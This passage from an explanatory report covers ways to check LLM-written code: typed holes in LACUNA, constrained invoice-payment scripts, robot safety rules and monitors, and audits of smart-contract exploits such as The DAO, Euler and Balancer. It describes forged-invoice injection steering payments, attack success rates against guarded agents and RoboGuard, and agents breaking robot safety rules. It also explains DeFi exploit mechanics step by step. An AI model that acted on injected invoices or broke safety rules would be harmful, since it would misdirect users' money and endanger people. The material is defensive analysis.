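1. It sends the model the task, the required type `Bill`, the surrounding code and a list of the variables available there.
2. The model writes Scala code that should produce a `Bill`.
3. The compiler checks this code as if a programmer had typed it at that spot.
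4. If the code passes, it runs. Otherwise the model receives the compiler's errors and tries again, up to a set number of times.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. The model's first line subtracts 50 correctly, but its second returns text. The compiler rejects both lines, so the balance stays at 100. In Python, the subtraction would have happened before the program failed. LACUNA's guarantee covers only errors the compiler can detect, so code that passes can still stop halfway if, for example, a bank refuses a payment.

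The code a model writes to fill a hole can use anything available there. If `bank` is available where the model is supposed to read an invoice, the model can write code that pays someone and then returns a valid `Bill`. With capture checking turned on, the compiler confines the code to the capabilities available at that point, so a reviewer can check what each hole gives access to before the code is written. Moving the hole into a separate function that receives only the message would prevent the code from using `bank`.

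Code in a hole can contain further holes, and nothing in the program's text limits how deeply they nest. Zhao and colleagues note that a difficult task and an accidental endless recursion can look the same from outside. In one set of tests, they limited nesting to 128 levels and each question to 600 seconds. The time limit is more useful, because 128 levels would allow about 10^38 calls if every call made two more.

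### LACUNA's results

Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, which an agent answers by searching about 100,000 documents. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the compiler rejected 8.6 percent of the pieces of generated code before they ran. The agent answered 27.1 percent of the questions correctly, and about two-thirds of all questions needed no retry.

The 8.6 percent measures how often the model wrote code that didn't compile. Many of those errors were probably harmless, and the figure doesn't include harmful code that compiled. The rate also varies with the model's skill and the task. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4 percent of the same model's code. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the rate ranged from 3.2 percent on retail tasks to 89 percent on telecom tasks.

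τ²-bench measures completed customer requests, not safety. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0 percent of 392 tasks, while the benchmark's standard agent, using ordinary tool calls, solved 90.0 percent. LACUNA was clearly worse, although Zhao and colleagues describe its result as on par with the standard agent's. The gap was smaller with Gemini, where LACUNA solved 29.1 percent and the standard agent 33.2 percent.

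In AgentDojo tests that limited each agent to the capabilities its task required, seven of 949 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 949 with o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues explain that the types don't stop an attacker from steering the model into misusing a capability the task needs, such as `bank` in the invoice plan.

### Unchecked code and generated policies

Recursive language models also write code that calls a model, but nothing checks the code before it runs. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab developed the method for texts too long for a model to read at once (*Recursive Language Models*, 2025). Software stores the text in a variable and gives the model only basic information about it, such as its length. The model writes Python that searches the text or splits it into pieces, and that can call a model on each piece. The software runs the code immediately and shows the model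 a short extract of the output. The model then writes more code, and the cycle repeats until the code stores a final answer.

Skipping the check is reasonable for answering questions about a document, since faulty code mostly produces a wrong answer. It would be a bad choice for paying bills, because someone who approves the loop in advance has approved any Python the model later writes, with whatever access the environment provides.

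Pact, a language presented at a workshop at the programming-language conference PLDI in June 2026, checks more kinds of generated material than LACUNA. A model can generate a type that later data must match, a workflow that runs as a subroutine, or a policy that restricts later operations. Pact checks each of these against the surrounding program as soon as the model generates it, and tries to recover if the check fails. Its developers report that it cut the model's output to roughly a third and halved running time compared with versions that used assertions.

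These savings don't show whether the generated policies were good. After reading a forged invoice, a model could generate a policy that allows payments only to accounts named in this week's invoices. That policy could fit the program and still allow the forged payment.

### Rigid plans and blank approvals

Without runtime model calls, the invoice plan would need fixed rules for finding the account number, such as taking the digits after the word "IBAN". Such rules work while suppliers keep their layouts, but fail on a photographed invoice or one that lists two accounts. A plan with fixed steps may also lack a step that nobody anticipated, which is one reason *ToolFence* (2026) gives for authorizing each call during the run.

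Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 with and without the ability to call a smaller model from its code, which provides some evidence on when such calls are useful. On OOLONG, where the agent has to interpret nearly every line of a long text, the calls raised the score from 36.0 to 56.0. On a version of BrowseComp-Plus with 1,000 documents per question, where the main difficulty is finding a few relevant passages, the score rose only from 88.0 to 91.3. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, the calls helped on OOLONG but lowered the scores on BrowseComp-Plus and on questions about software. With or without the calls, the main model kept writing new code after seeing results, so neither version was a fixed plan.

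Reading a week's invoices is more like OOLONG, since each message needs interpretation. That is a good argument for keeping a model in the loop, but not for leaving everything to it. In LACUNA, the whole invoice plan could be one line:

```
agent("Pay this week's bills")
```

A user who approves this line is approving code that has not been written yet. The compiler will check that code later, but no person will have seen it.

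Zhao and colleagues show that a program can also fall between these extremes. They write a code-review function as a single hole, as ordinary code with holes for the comments on risky files, and entirely as ordinary code. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) recommends the mixed form, in which the program controls the order of steps and calls a model only where a task needs judgment. The invoice plan already has this form. Its weakness is that it takes the account number from the model's answer, even though the user probably already has the real suppliers' numbers.

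### Narrowing the extract step

The plan could ask the model to choose a supplier from a list and take the account number from the user's own records:

```
options = list(suppliers) + ["none of these"]
for message in invoices:
    sender = model.choose(message, options)
    amount = model.extract_amount(message)
    if sender in suppliers and 0 < amount < 500:
        bank.pay(suppliers[sender], amount)
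```

Here `suppliers` is a table of names and account numbers that the user has approved. With seven suppliers, the model has eight options, so the choice of payee leaves three bits open instead of about 60. The amount still leaves about nine bits open. At worst, a forged invoice can now send 499 euros to one of the user's real suppliers. The user could probably get the money back, and the attacker would gain nothing unless they are one of those suppliers.

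The new version won't pay a supplier that isn't on the list, so the summary should mention any invoice for which the model chose "none of these". The model can also pick the wrong supplier or misread the amount.

An allowlist of accounts, like the one in the `SupplierPayments` class, would have a similar effect without changing the extract step, since a misread digit would usually stop the payment. *DRIFT* (2025) applies a related idea to planned tool calls in general by writing a checklist for their arguments before the run. For the invoice plan, such a checklist would be only as reliable as the user's information about the suppliers.

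A postcondition can catch other mistakes. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) describes a language that accepts a model's result only if it passes a check. The invoice plan could require that the account number appear in the message and that its check digits be correct. This would catch most misread digits and invented numbers, but a forged invoice with a valid account number would pass.

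The plan could also ask for a second approval during the run. It would read all the invoices, then show the user the payees, account numbers and amounts that the original review couldn't include, and pay only after the user agreed. People give less attention to frequent prompts, as with Claude Code, so it would be better to pay the seven known suppliers automatically and ask only about other invoices.

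The model can also change after the review. In the script, `model` may refer to a service whose provider later replaces the underlying model, and the new one may read the same invoice differently. Earlier trial runs would then be poor evidence of how accurately the plan reads amounts. Naming a dated version helps until the provider retires it. A user who runs the model on their own computer can keep its files and check their hash, as with a package, although even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same message. The list of suppliers still restricts who gets paid if the model changes, but the user would need to test again how accurately the plan reads amounts.

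## Robot programs written by language models

A robot program works with estimates throughout. A camera estimates where a box is, the arm reaches that spot with a small error, and the box may slip on the way. In the invoice plan, by contrast, a number stays the same once it is entered, though the language model may have misread it. Researchers have had language models write robot programs since 2022. They have tried most of the checks that apply to ordinary scripts, plus some that apply only to machines that move.

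### Early robot programs

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, showed a language model a few commands, each followed by Python code that carries it out. The model then wrote code for new commands, using functions that detect objects and move the robot. When told to move rightwards until it saw the apple, it wrote:

```
while not detect_object("apple"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
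```

A reader can tell that the robot will keep moving if the detector never reports an apple, but it is less clear whether the robot will stop if the detector does report one. No line sets the speed back to zero, so the robot stops only if the `set_velocity` command expires on its own.

Before running a program, the software checked that the program didn't import libraries, call `exec` or `eval`, or use Python's special names that start with two underscores. In simulated tasks with colored blocks and bowls, the programs completed 80 percent of multi-step jobs with unfamiliar instructions. A model that planned in plain language completed 64 percent, and CLIPort, a neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, completed none. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell in advance whether a program would be correct.

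*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) added preconditions to the programs. Before the robot grabs a piece of salmon, for example, the program asserts that the robot is close to it, and if it isn't, the program first calls `find('salmon')`. In a simulated home, GPT-3's programs succeeded in 34 percent of runs with these assertions and 28 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model decided whether each assertion was true by reading a description of the simulated home. On a real robot arm, Singh and colleagues left the assertions out because of real-world uncertainty, even though that uncertainty is the main reason to want them.

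### Coding agents and frozen programs

Early systems depended on ready-made functions for whole movements, such as picking up one object and putting it on another. In the tests for *CaP-X* (2026), no model that wrote a program in one attempt matched human-written programs, which succeeded 88.5 percent of the time. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of the field by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports that 88.5 percent figure and also describes OpenRUA, which gives a coding agent little more than a terminal and the robot's basic motion commands. With Claude Opus 5, OpenRUA reached 99.0 percent on the CaP-X benchmark, although its simulator pauses while the agent is reasoning.

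Programs written by language models have also worked well on real robots. In a system called ACE-CaP-0, Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs on two real robot arms. The researchers then froze the programs, which succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks with no person or agent involved.

A frozen program is easier to review because its text is fixed, but it is less flexible. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes URAI, in which the agent decides what to do after each tool finishes. Li and colleagues report that agents working this way succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for a program written in advance with the same tools. Formats that are easier to analyze may also perform worse. In one comparison from the survey, ordinary code spread over several files succeeded in 70 percent of simulated tasks, behavior trees in 34 percent and state machines in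 18 percent. Different models wrote some of these programs, so the format may not be the only cause of the differences.

Few of the remaining failures are visible in the code. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) found that program bugs caused 3 percent of failures at first and none after two rounds of feedback. The share caused by faulty object placement grew from 31 to 39 percent because the improved programs got further before failing.

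### Functions, arguments and preconditions

Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, had a real robot fetch a box containing a multimeter from one table and put it on another. Their agent chose one action at a time, but a program for the same job could look like this:

```
go_to("table 3")
look_at("table 3")
box = find("box")
pick(box)
go_to("table 2")
place(box, "table 2")
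```

A reader can easily see the order of actions and that the robot handles only one object, but can't tell whether `find` will return the right box, whether the gripper will hold it, or whether the arm will avoid a cup next to it.

The simplest check compares each call with a list of the robot's functions and their arguments. It would reject `fly_to("Paris")`. The robot in the field report had a list of eight permitted actions, but all their arguments were plain text. A type checker would therefore accept `place("table 2", "box")`, a call to put the table on the box. With separate types for objects and surfaces, the checker would reject it.

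The next check covers each skill's preconditions. Picking up an object requires an empty gripper, and software can track that from line to line. If the program called `pick` again before `place`, the check would fail. Other preconditions depend on the room, so the robot has to look. NeSyRo, another system in the survey, uses a solver to compare the code with the task's specification, and it uses a classical planner to test each precondition against the robot's observations. If a fact is missing, the system writes code to find it. On a real arm with a partial view of the scene, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5 percent of trials and took seven irreversible actions, while Code as Policies succeeded in 10.6 percent and took 53.

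### A rule about looking first

Lima and colleagues' robot wasn't supposed to put anything on a table it hadn't looked at, since it might hit an object it didn't know about. For table 2, the rule in temporal logic is:

```
(not place_2) W look_2
```

The operator `W`, or "weak until", requires the left side to stay true until the right side becomes true, or forever if the right side never does. The ordinary "until" operator would also require the robot to look at table 2 eventually, even in a plan that puts nothing there. Dantas and colleagues note that temporal logic normally describes infinite sequences, so checkers use a finite version for plans that end.

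Software can turn this rule into a machine with two states, "not seen" and "seen". The machine starts in "not seen" and moves to "seen" when the robot looks at table 2. Placing something on table 2 while the machine is in "not seen" breaks the rule. The first five calls of the box program leave the machine in "not seen", and the sixth places something on table 2, so the checker rejects the program.

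Adding `look_at("table 2")` just before the last line satisfies the rule, but the robot's camera is on its arm, and turning the arm to look would tip the multimeter out of the box. That repair would break a second rule, that the robot must never look around while holding a full box. The robot therefore has to visit table 2 and look at it before fetching the box. Lima and colleagues' agent found this order by itself.

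The new order satisfies both rules, but it leaves the robot with older information. If someone puts a cup on table 2 while the robot is at table 3, table 2 still counts as seen under the rule.

### Solvers and language models as checkers

Some systems that use temporal logic leave it to a language model to judge the plan. In *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), a language model translates the user's instruction into a formula. A program called Spot checks only the formula's syntax, and no solver compares the plan with the formula. Instead, a language model goes through the plan and decides whether to keep, move or remove each action, or to add a missing one before it.

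They tested this on 71 household instructions, using plans written by small models, and compared the results with reference plans.

| Plans | Order errors per plan | Missing actions per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original, by Llama 3.2 1B | 16.48 | 10.28 |
| Best of three simpler checkers, using Llama | 16.80 | 10.38 |
| VerifyLLM, using Llama | 15.12 | 11.18 |
| VerifyLLM, using Claude | 9.47 | 10.17 |

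Most of the improvement in step order came from switching to Claude. Without the formulas, Claude still reduced order errors to 9.80, so the formulas added little. This makes sense if they resemble the paper's simplified example, which requires heating water, adding tea and serving it but doesn't specify an order. The error measure is also crude because it compares plans position by position, so a plan that omits only its first step gets an order error at nearly every later position.

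VerifyLLM may improve plans but guarantees nothing about them. The same is true of *SafePlan* (2025), where a language model reasons in prose about preconditions, postconditions and invariants.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, in which a designer writes general rules such as "do not harm humans". A language model combines these rules with the robot's current map to produce temporal-logic formulas. The model isn't given the user's request, so a malicious user can't get it to drop a rule. Ordinary software then checks the proposed plan with an automaton like the two-state machine above. If the plan violates a formula, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that doesn't.

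In simulated and real-world tests on a wheeled robot, attackers tried to make a GPT-4o planner do harm. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3 percent to less than 2.5 percent. Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. The plan can still be unsafe if the language model writes the wrong formulas or the map doesn't include a person who has just come in. And because the formulas refer to calls such as `goto(region_2)`, a ban on that call wouldn't by itself stop the robot from crossing region 2 on its way somewhere else.

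RoboGuard performed worse in a later benchmark in Li and colleagues' survey, which used a different planner. It reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 81 to 31 percent, but another attack, called conceptual deception, still succeeded 94 percent of the time.

Solvers can also detect commands that no plan could satisfy. Lang2LTL translates navigation commands into temporal logic and gives them to a planner. On a four-legged robot, it handled 52 commands correctly, including 12 impossible ones, which it rejected. Code as Policies produced acceptable behavior for 23 of the 52 and didn't explicitly identify any of the impossible ones.

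### Reach, collisions and simulation

A program can follow every rule about the order of actions and still include a movement the arm can't make. To catch this, software first looks for joint angles that would put the gripper in the right place. It then tests points along the path for overlap between a 3D model of the arm and models of the known obstacles. In PRoC3S, for example, a language model writes a function with some numbers left open, such as the exact spot for an object. Software then tries different values until a set of them passes the checks for reach, collisions, grasp and placement.

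Passing narrowly is riskier than passing easily. *T3 Planner* (2025) therefore uses signal temporal logic, which measures by how much a motion satisfies a rule. Suppose the gripper must stay at least 5 centimeters from a cup:

```
margin = smallest distance to the cup - 5 cm
```

Suppose a rule requires a robot to stay at least 5 centimeters from a cup. If the planned path comes within 7 centimeters of the cup, the margin is 2 centimeters. A negative margin means the path breaks the rule. But if the camera's estimate of the cup's position is off by 3 centimeters, the real distance could be only 4 centimeters, and the robot would break the rule even though the plan passed the check.

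Simulation tests the whole motion, including what happens when objects touch. In *RoboCritics* (2026), checking programs examine the resulting movement for hazards, such as places where two parts of the arm could pinch someone's hand. The user approves any corrections. Simulators can also reveal errors that static checks miss, such as a suction gripper letting go at the wrong height.

Programs that work in simulation don't always work on real robots. ReSkill, a system in the survey, rebuilds real tasks in simulation and develops its programs there. Its programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. In the ACE-CaP-0 study, a program developed entirely in simulation to plug in a charger never worked on the real arm because it failed to grasp the plug. When the agent developed the program on the real arm and used simulation only as an aid, the final program succeeded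 every time. Contact is hard to simulate because small errors in friction, shape or position can change whether an object slips.

### Errors that look like ordinary values

When a camera system makes a mistake, the program still receives a normal-looking result. For example, `find("box")` returns a position whether it has found the box or a similar-looking toolbox, so no type check or temporal-logic rule can detect the error.

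Checking the result afterwards often depends on the same cameras. On FailBench, a test of whether models can judge from images if a robot has succeeded, the best of 13 models had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. In another study, a robot took apart electric-car batteries, and in one configuration 11 of its 13 failures on the harder task were false reports of success, in which the system recorded screws as removed when they were still in place. If a program checked this record before lifting the cover, its precondition would be met and the robot would pull on a cover that was still screwed down.

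### Limits that apply while the robot moves

Lima and colleagues' field report describes several failures that no one would have spotted by reading the plan. When a user asked for a tool to drive screws, the agent chose a screwdriver, although it had been warned in its instructions that the screwdriver was hard to grasp. The planned movement would have hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. On another occasion, the robot was grasping a bleach bottle when tension in a cable on its arm triggered the emergency stop.

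The robot also sometimes put objects down without checking for free space. Lima and colleagues repeated important safety rules in several parts of the agent's instructions, but the agent still broke them occasionally. It noticed new events only between actions, so in simulation an outdoor robot could keep driving away from its charger after its battery ran low. Lima and colleagues reported no success rates for these demonstrations, and the agent used o3, an older model. A newer model might follow its instructions better, but it still couldn't react during an action that it can't interrupt.

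Robots therefore need limits that work without the agent. A speed limit is one of the simplest. If a robot moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and brakes with deceleration *a*, it travels this far before stopping:

```
stopping distance = v * t + v^2 / (2 * a)
```

A robot arm moving at 1 meter per second needs 20 centimeters to stop if it has a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and decelerates at 5 meters per second squared. At a quarter of that speed, it needs about 3 centimeters. The calculation holds for any program, including an unreviewed one, but a sensor still has to detect a person in time.

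Limits can also restrict where a robot goes. DroneServer checks every command to keep drones inside a permitted zone. In 110 simulated trials designed to make a drone leave the zone, the language model refused 48 commands, the server blocked the other 62, and no drone got out. *EvoPlan* (2026) instead checks measurements from the robot against rules in signal temporal logic, so it can detect a violation even if every command looked harmless.

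Some run-time guards are models, which makes them more flexible but less reliable. LEASH uses one to judge the task, each proposed action, and each opening of the gripper. In 92 simulated tasks, it reduced the rate of harm from 11 percent to zero with GPT-6 Astra as the planner, and from 61 to 13 percent with GPT-6 Luna.

Stopping is not always safe, since a drone has to keep flying and an arm may be holding something over a person. Limits on speed and position also don't ensure that the robot does the task correctly. A robot can stay within these limits and still carry the box to the wrong table, a mistake that anyone reading the six-line program could have caught.

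## Exploits of public, audited smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain for running them. Few programs have as many hostile readers. A contract does exactly what its code specifies, and there is no bank employee to stop an odd payment. Anyone can send it requests, and often anyone can read its code. Xiao, Killian and colleagues considered 39,000 recently traded tokens for a study of AI agents, and about 60 percent had verified source code on a public website.

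Readable code can still be unsafe. The owners of valuable public smart contracts usually pay experts to audit them, yet attackers have taken hundreds of millions of dollars from these contracts.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. Members bought shares with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on what to fund. According to Osterrieder (2025), it raised $150 million in 28 days in 2016 and at its peak held 14 percent of all ether. Members who disagreed with the majority could leave and take their share with them. In simplified form, leaving worked like this:

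```
def leave(member):
    amount = balance[member]
    send(member, amount)
    balance[member] = 0
```

Someone reading this code from top to bottom could miss its flaw. A member can be another contract, and sending ether to a contract runs that contract's code. That code can call `leave` again before the first call reaches its last line, an attack known as reentrancy. Suppose the fund holds 100 ether, 10 of which belong to the attacker.

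| Step | Event | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker's contract calls `leave` | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | The fund sends 10 ether, which starts the attacker's code | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | That code calls `leave` again, and the fund sends another 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 4 | The same thing happens once more | 10 | 70 |
| 5 | The attacker's code stops, and all three calls set the balance to 0 | 0 | 70 |

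The attacker put in 10 ether and got 30 out. Swapping the last two lines of the function would have prevented this, because the balance would have been zero by the second call. The real function, `splitDAO`, was longer and moved the ether into a new fund, but it also cleared the balance too late.

Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) gave an early count of the loss as over 2 million ether, then worth $40 million. The flaw was in the original code. An audit of the software that runs Ethereum contracts had already identified reentrancy as a risk to applications, and the blog had called for a moratorium on The DAO. Osterrieder dates the discovery of the flaw in `splitDAO` to 9 June, eight days before the blog reported the theft. Reading the code had exposed the flaw, but the money had not been moved out of the contract.

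Short contracts can have the same problem. Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* (2016) describes a 31-line token contract that checked its records at the start of each function. An attacker could start a withdrawal, which lowered the contract's record of its holdings, and return the same ether before the withdrawal finished. The contract then held more than its record showed, and the attacker could take the excess. The invoice plan also pays each bill before adding it to `paid`, but the bank can't call back into the script, so a reviewer can safely read its lines in order.

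### Euler

Euler is a lending service on Ethereum. Its borrowers have to keep collateral worth more than their debt. If an account falls short, anyone can take on part of its debt and receive its collateral at a discount. The discount grows with the shortfall, up to 20 percent.

Stephens, chief executive of the audit firm Veridise, explains that Euler's other functions for moving funds all ended by checking that the user's collateral still covered the debt. The exception was `donateToReserves`, which let users give collateral away. No ordinary user would want to make an account insolvent by donating to Euler, but an attacker could profit from it. In round numbers, it works like this:

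1. The attacker deposits 5, borrows 95 and deposits that as well. The account now has collateral of 100 and a debt of 95, about the most that Euler allows.
2. The attacker donates 25, leaving collateral of 75 and a debt of 95.
3. A second account, also the attacker's, takes over the collateral of 75 at a 20 percent discount, so it takes on only 60 of the debt.
4. The second account is now worth 15. The first has no collateral and a debt of 35 that nobody will repay.

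The attacker has turned 5 into 15 at the other depositors' expense. In Cyfrin's reconstruction of the real attack, one account held about 411 million units of collateral and owed 390 million before it donated 100 million. The attacker took about $197 million in March 2023. Over the next three weeks, Euler recovered assets worth about $240 million, more than the original loss because the price of ether had risen.

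The vulnerable function was part of a security fix. According to Euler, an outside researcher had reported a small flaw that all previous auditors had missed about a year earlier. Euler's developers added `donateToReserves` to repair existing markets, and an auditor reviewed the change. That auditor also insured Euler for up to $10 million, so it had a good reason to be careful. The change went live by July 2022, and nobody reported the missing check in the following eight months, although Euler offered a $1 million reward for critical bugs.

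DL News counts six audits of this version of Euler, but any done before the fix couldn't have found a flaw in the fix. CryptoPotato reports that Omniscia, one of the auditors, said the function was outside the scope of its audits. Sherlock, which had examined Euler, agreed to pay a $4.5 million claim, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023).

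The check was therefore missing from a later change that an auditor had reviewed, but the profit came from how that change interacted with the older rules on borrowing and discounts. Stephens argues that a review limited to the changed lines can't reveal such an interaction. He also says that Veridise's static analyzer flags only `donateToReserves` in that contract when given the rule that every function that can change a balance must check solvency. His claim is plausible, but it comes from the tool's vendor, and the rule is much easier to choose after the attack.

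### Balancer

Balancer is an exchange where users trade against shared pools of tokens, and a formula sets each price from the pool's holdings. Before applying the formula, some pools multiply each amount by a factor that includes the token's exchange rate. The result has to be a whole number, and the code always rounded it down. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give the factor from one attack:

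```
17         * 1.0581324...  =  17.98...          ->  17
17,000,000 * 1.0581324...  =  17,988,250.95...  ->  17,988,250
```

The rounding error is negligible for the larger amount. But when a trader asked for 17 units, the pool rounded their converted value down from nearly 18 to 17. This cancelled the conversion, so the pool charged too little.

For many tokens, one unit is a billionth of a billionth of a token, so the attacker first had to make such tiny amounts significant. Balancer let traders borrow pool shares during a batch of trades and repay them at the end. On 3 November 2025, the attacker swapped borrowed shares for nearly all the tokens in a pool, then repeated a cycle of trades that included an underpriced purchase, often of 17 of the 18 remaining units. Rekt's *Balancer* describes more than 65 of these tiny trades in a single transaction. The trades lowered the pool's value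 under the formula, which made the borrowed shares cheap to repay. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total loss, including losses from projects that had copied Balancer's code, at over $125 million, with about $45 million reportedly recovered.

Balancer's developers knew about the rounding and wrote in a comment next to it that its impact "is expected to be minimal". In an early version of the comment, they added that there would be no error unless someone overrode the scaling factor. In July 2021, the developers overrode it in a new type of pool.

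Three of Balancer's auditors have explained how the flaw survived their reviews: Brener and colleagues, Trail of Bits in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), and Certora in *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025).

| Reviewer | Date | Why the flaw survived |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin | February–March and August–September 2021 | The pools it audited didn't use exchange rates. The type that suffered most entered the code ten days after the second audit |
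| Trail of Bits | October 2021 | It reported the rounding in another type of pool but couldn't determine whether anyone could exploit it |
| Trail of Bits | September 2022 | It reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but not the mathematical library they used |
| Certora | 2022 | It proved two properties that don't restrict rounding |

These firms' accounts are consistent, though each has a reputation to protect. A later change broke an assumption that the reviewed code depended on, and the attack also required low balances and deferred settlement. Each reviewer saw part of this, and Trail of Bits identified the relevant line of code.

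### How often audits and tools fail

A list of audited contracts that failed doesn't show whether audits work. Owners are most likely to pay for an audit when a contract holds a lot of money, which also makes it a better target. If 90 percent of valuable contracts have been audited, and an audit halves the risk of an exploit, about 82 percent of the exploited ones will still have been audited. A fair test would compare audited and unaudited contracts that hold similar sums, but such data are hard to find.

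Successful audits also rarely make the news. Brener and colleagues report that OpenZeppelin has found over 700 serious vulnerabilities before release, but no one can know how many of them attackers would have exploited. An earlier survey by Perez and Livshits found that attackers had exploited only 1.98 percent of about 23,000 contracts that academic papers had labeled vulnerable. Some of the rest were probably mislabeled, and others may have held too little money to be worth attacking.

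The evidence on automated tools is better. Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, ran five of them on contracts from 127 real attacks that caused $2.3 billion in losses. Only 32 of the attacks exploited a kind of flaw that any of the tools checked for, and the tools found the flaw in 11 of those. All 11 were reentrancy flaws, like The DAO's. Slither, a static analyzer, found all of them, while Mythril, which uses symbolic execution, found one and the other three tools found none. Slither also reported 69 other possible reentrancy problems. The researchers didn't check these by hand, but they argue that most such reports must be false or harmless, since attackers would have had a strong financial incentive to exploit real flaws.

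The most common cause, behind 42 of the attacks, was missing logic or a missing sanity check, as at Euler. None of the five tools could detect this because someone first has to specify which check should be there. Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools that accept such specifications could have prevented 47 of the attacks, but they didn't test any such tools, so the figure assumes that someone would have written the right specification. In their survey of practitioners, 76 percent of auditors spent at most a fifth of their audit time on tools, so auditing in 2023 was still mostly people reading code.

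### Language models as auditors and attackers

Language models can now find many flaws that those tools couldn't. Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent receives a contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain, and has an hour to write a program that takes money from the contract. With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 contracts. Some of these attacks may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers separately examined contracts exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Three models together succeeded on 55.8 percent of those.

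*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 contracts in an updated version that used attacks from 2026. Twelve is a small sample, and Anthropic was testing its own model. Every contract also had a flaw that someone had already exploited, whereas a new contract may not have an exploitable flaw.

Xiao and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, and the models found two new vulnerabilities. In the first contract, the developers had left out the word `view`, which marks a function as read-only. Without it, a function meant to estimate a user's reward also credited the user with tokens. Marking functions this way is a simple form of effect typing, but it was optional here. The second contract didn't check who was collecting certain fees, and a real attacker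 exploited that flaw four days after the models found it.

The two flaws were worth $3,694 in simulation, and running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the search was barely profitable. It's unclear how many flaws the models missed.

Another benchmark, EVMbench, tests whether agents can detect, repair and exploit 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audited projects. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), EVMbench's developers concluded that finding the flaw was the main difficulty. Finding the flaw was also the main difficulty for people at Euler, where one more line would have fixed the function.

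Developers can run the same agents on their own contracts before release. GPT-5 cost an average of $1.22 per contract, and an exploit that works in simulation shows that the flaw is real. Finding no exploit is weaker evidence that a contract is safe, because an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the developer missed. Contracts already in use are harder to protect, since newer models can search code that earlier reviewers passed and the owners may be unable to change it. Rekt reports that Balancer could not pause some of its older pools during the attack because the period when it could pause them had expired. Copycat attacks began 53 minutes after the first theft, and 27 projects that had copied Balancer's code had the same flaw.

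### What the proofs covered

Certora's proofs for Balancer showed that users' pool shares never add up to more than the total supply, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets. Neither property limits what a single trade should cost, so the proofs didn't rule out the attack. Certora had also simplified the pool's mathematical functions to make the proofs manageable, which it acknowledges can hide small rounding errors.

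After the attack, Certora identified two properties that would have caught the flaw. One is that no operation may lower the value of a pool share. The other is that swapping a token for another and back must never make a profit:

```
b  = swap(A to B, a1)
a2 = swap(B to A, b)
a2 <= a1
```

Neither property mentions rounding, so someone could have written them without foreseeing this attack. Good specifications often describe what users would be upset to lose, and the verifier then searches for ways they could lose it.

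Formal verification did better on version 3 of Balancer. Certora proved the swap property for a simplified version of its pools, and both Certora and Trail of Bits found that version 3 didn't have the flaw. The proof doesn't fully explain this result, since the developers had also specified a rounding direction for every calculation and removed the pools that traded their own shares. In April, Certora (2025) had argued that automated verification easily finds rounding errors that people overlook, and described bugs it had found this way in a live service. The missed flaw at Balancer is consistent with that claim, because nobody had given the verifier a property that the flaw violated.

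A correct contract can still send funds to a thief. In April 2026, an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO even though its contract worked as designed, according to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026). The contract relied on a single outside service to confirm messages from other blockchains, and the attacker had compromised that service. OpenZeppelin (2026) lists a $1.4 billion theft from a wallet of the exchange Bybit among the incidents of 2025, more than ten times the loss at Balancer.

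### How far the comparison goes

An agent's plan is easier to protect than a contract in several ways. Strangers can call a contract's functions in any order for years, and they can borrow millions for a single transaction. The invoice plan may run once, for a few minutes, for a known user. A stranger can only send it invoices, and can steal less than 500 euros with each one. If someone finds a flaw, the agent can write a new plan next week.

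However, plans get much less scrutiny than audited contracts. OpenZeppelin's first audit of Balancer lasted about five weeks, while a user may approve a plan in seconds, and reviewers of ordinary code miss many flaws even when they take their time. An audit can also protect a contract for years, but each new plan needs its own review. Finally, a contract's code determines its payments, whereas the invoice plan's code does not fully do so, because a language model reads the account number.

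Small losses can also add up. If one model writes nearly the same invoice script for 10,000 users, a forged invoice that works on one script will probably work on most of the others, much as one attack worked on the copies of Balancer. At 499 euros each, 10,000 losses would total almost 5 million euros.

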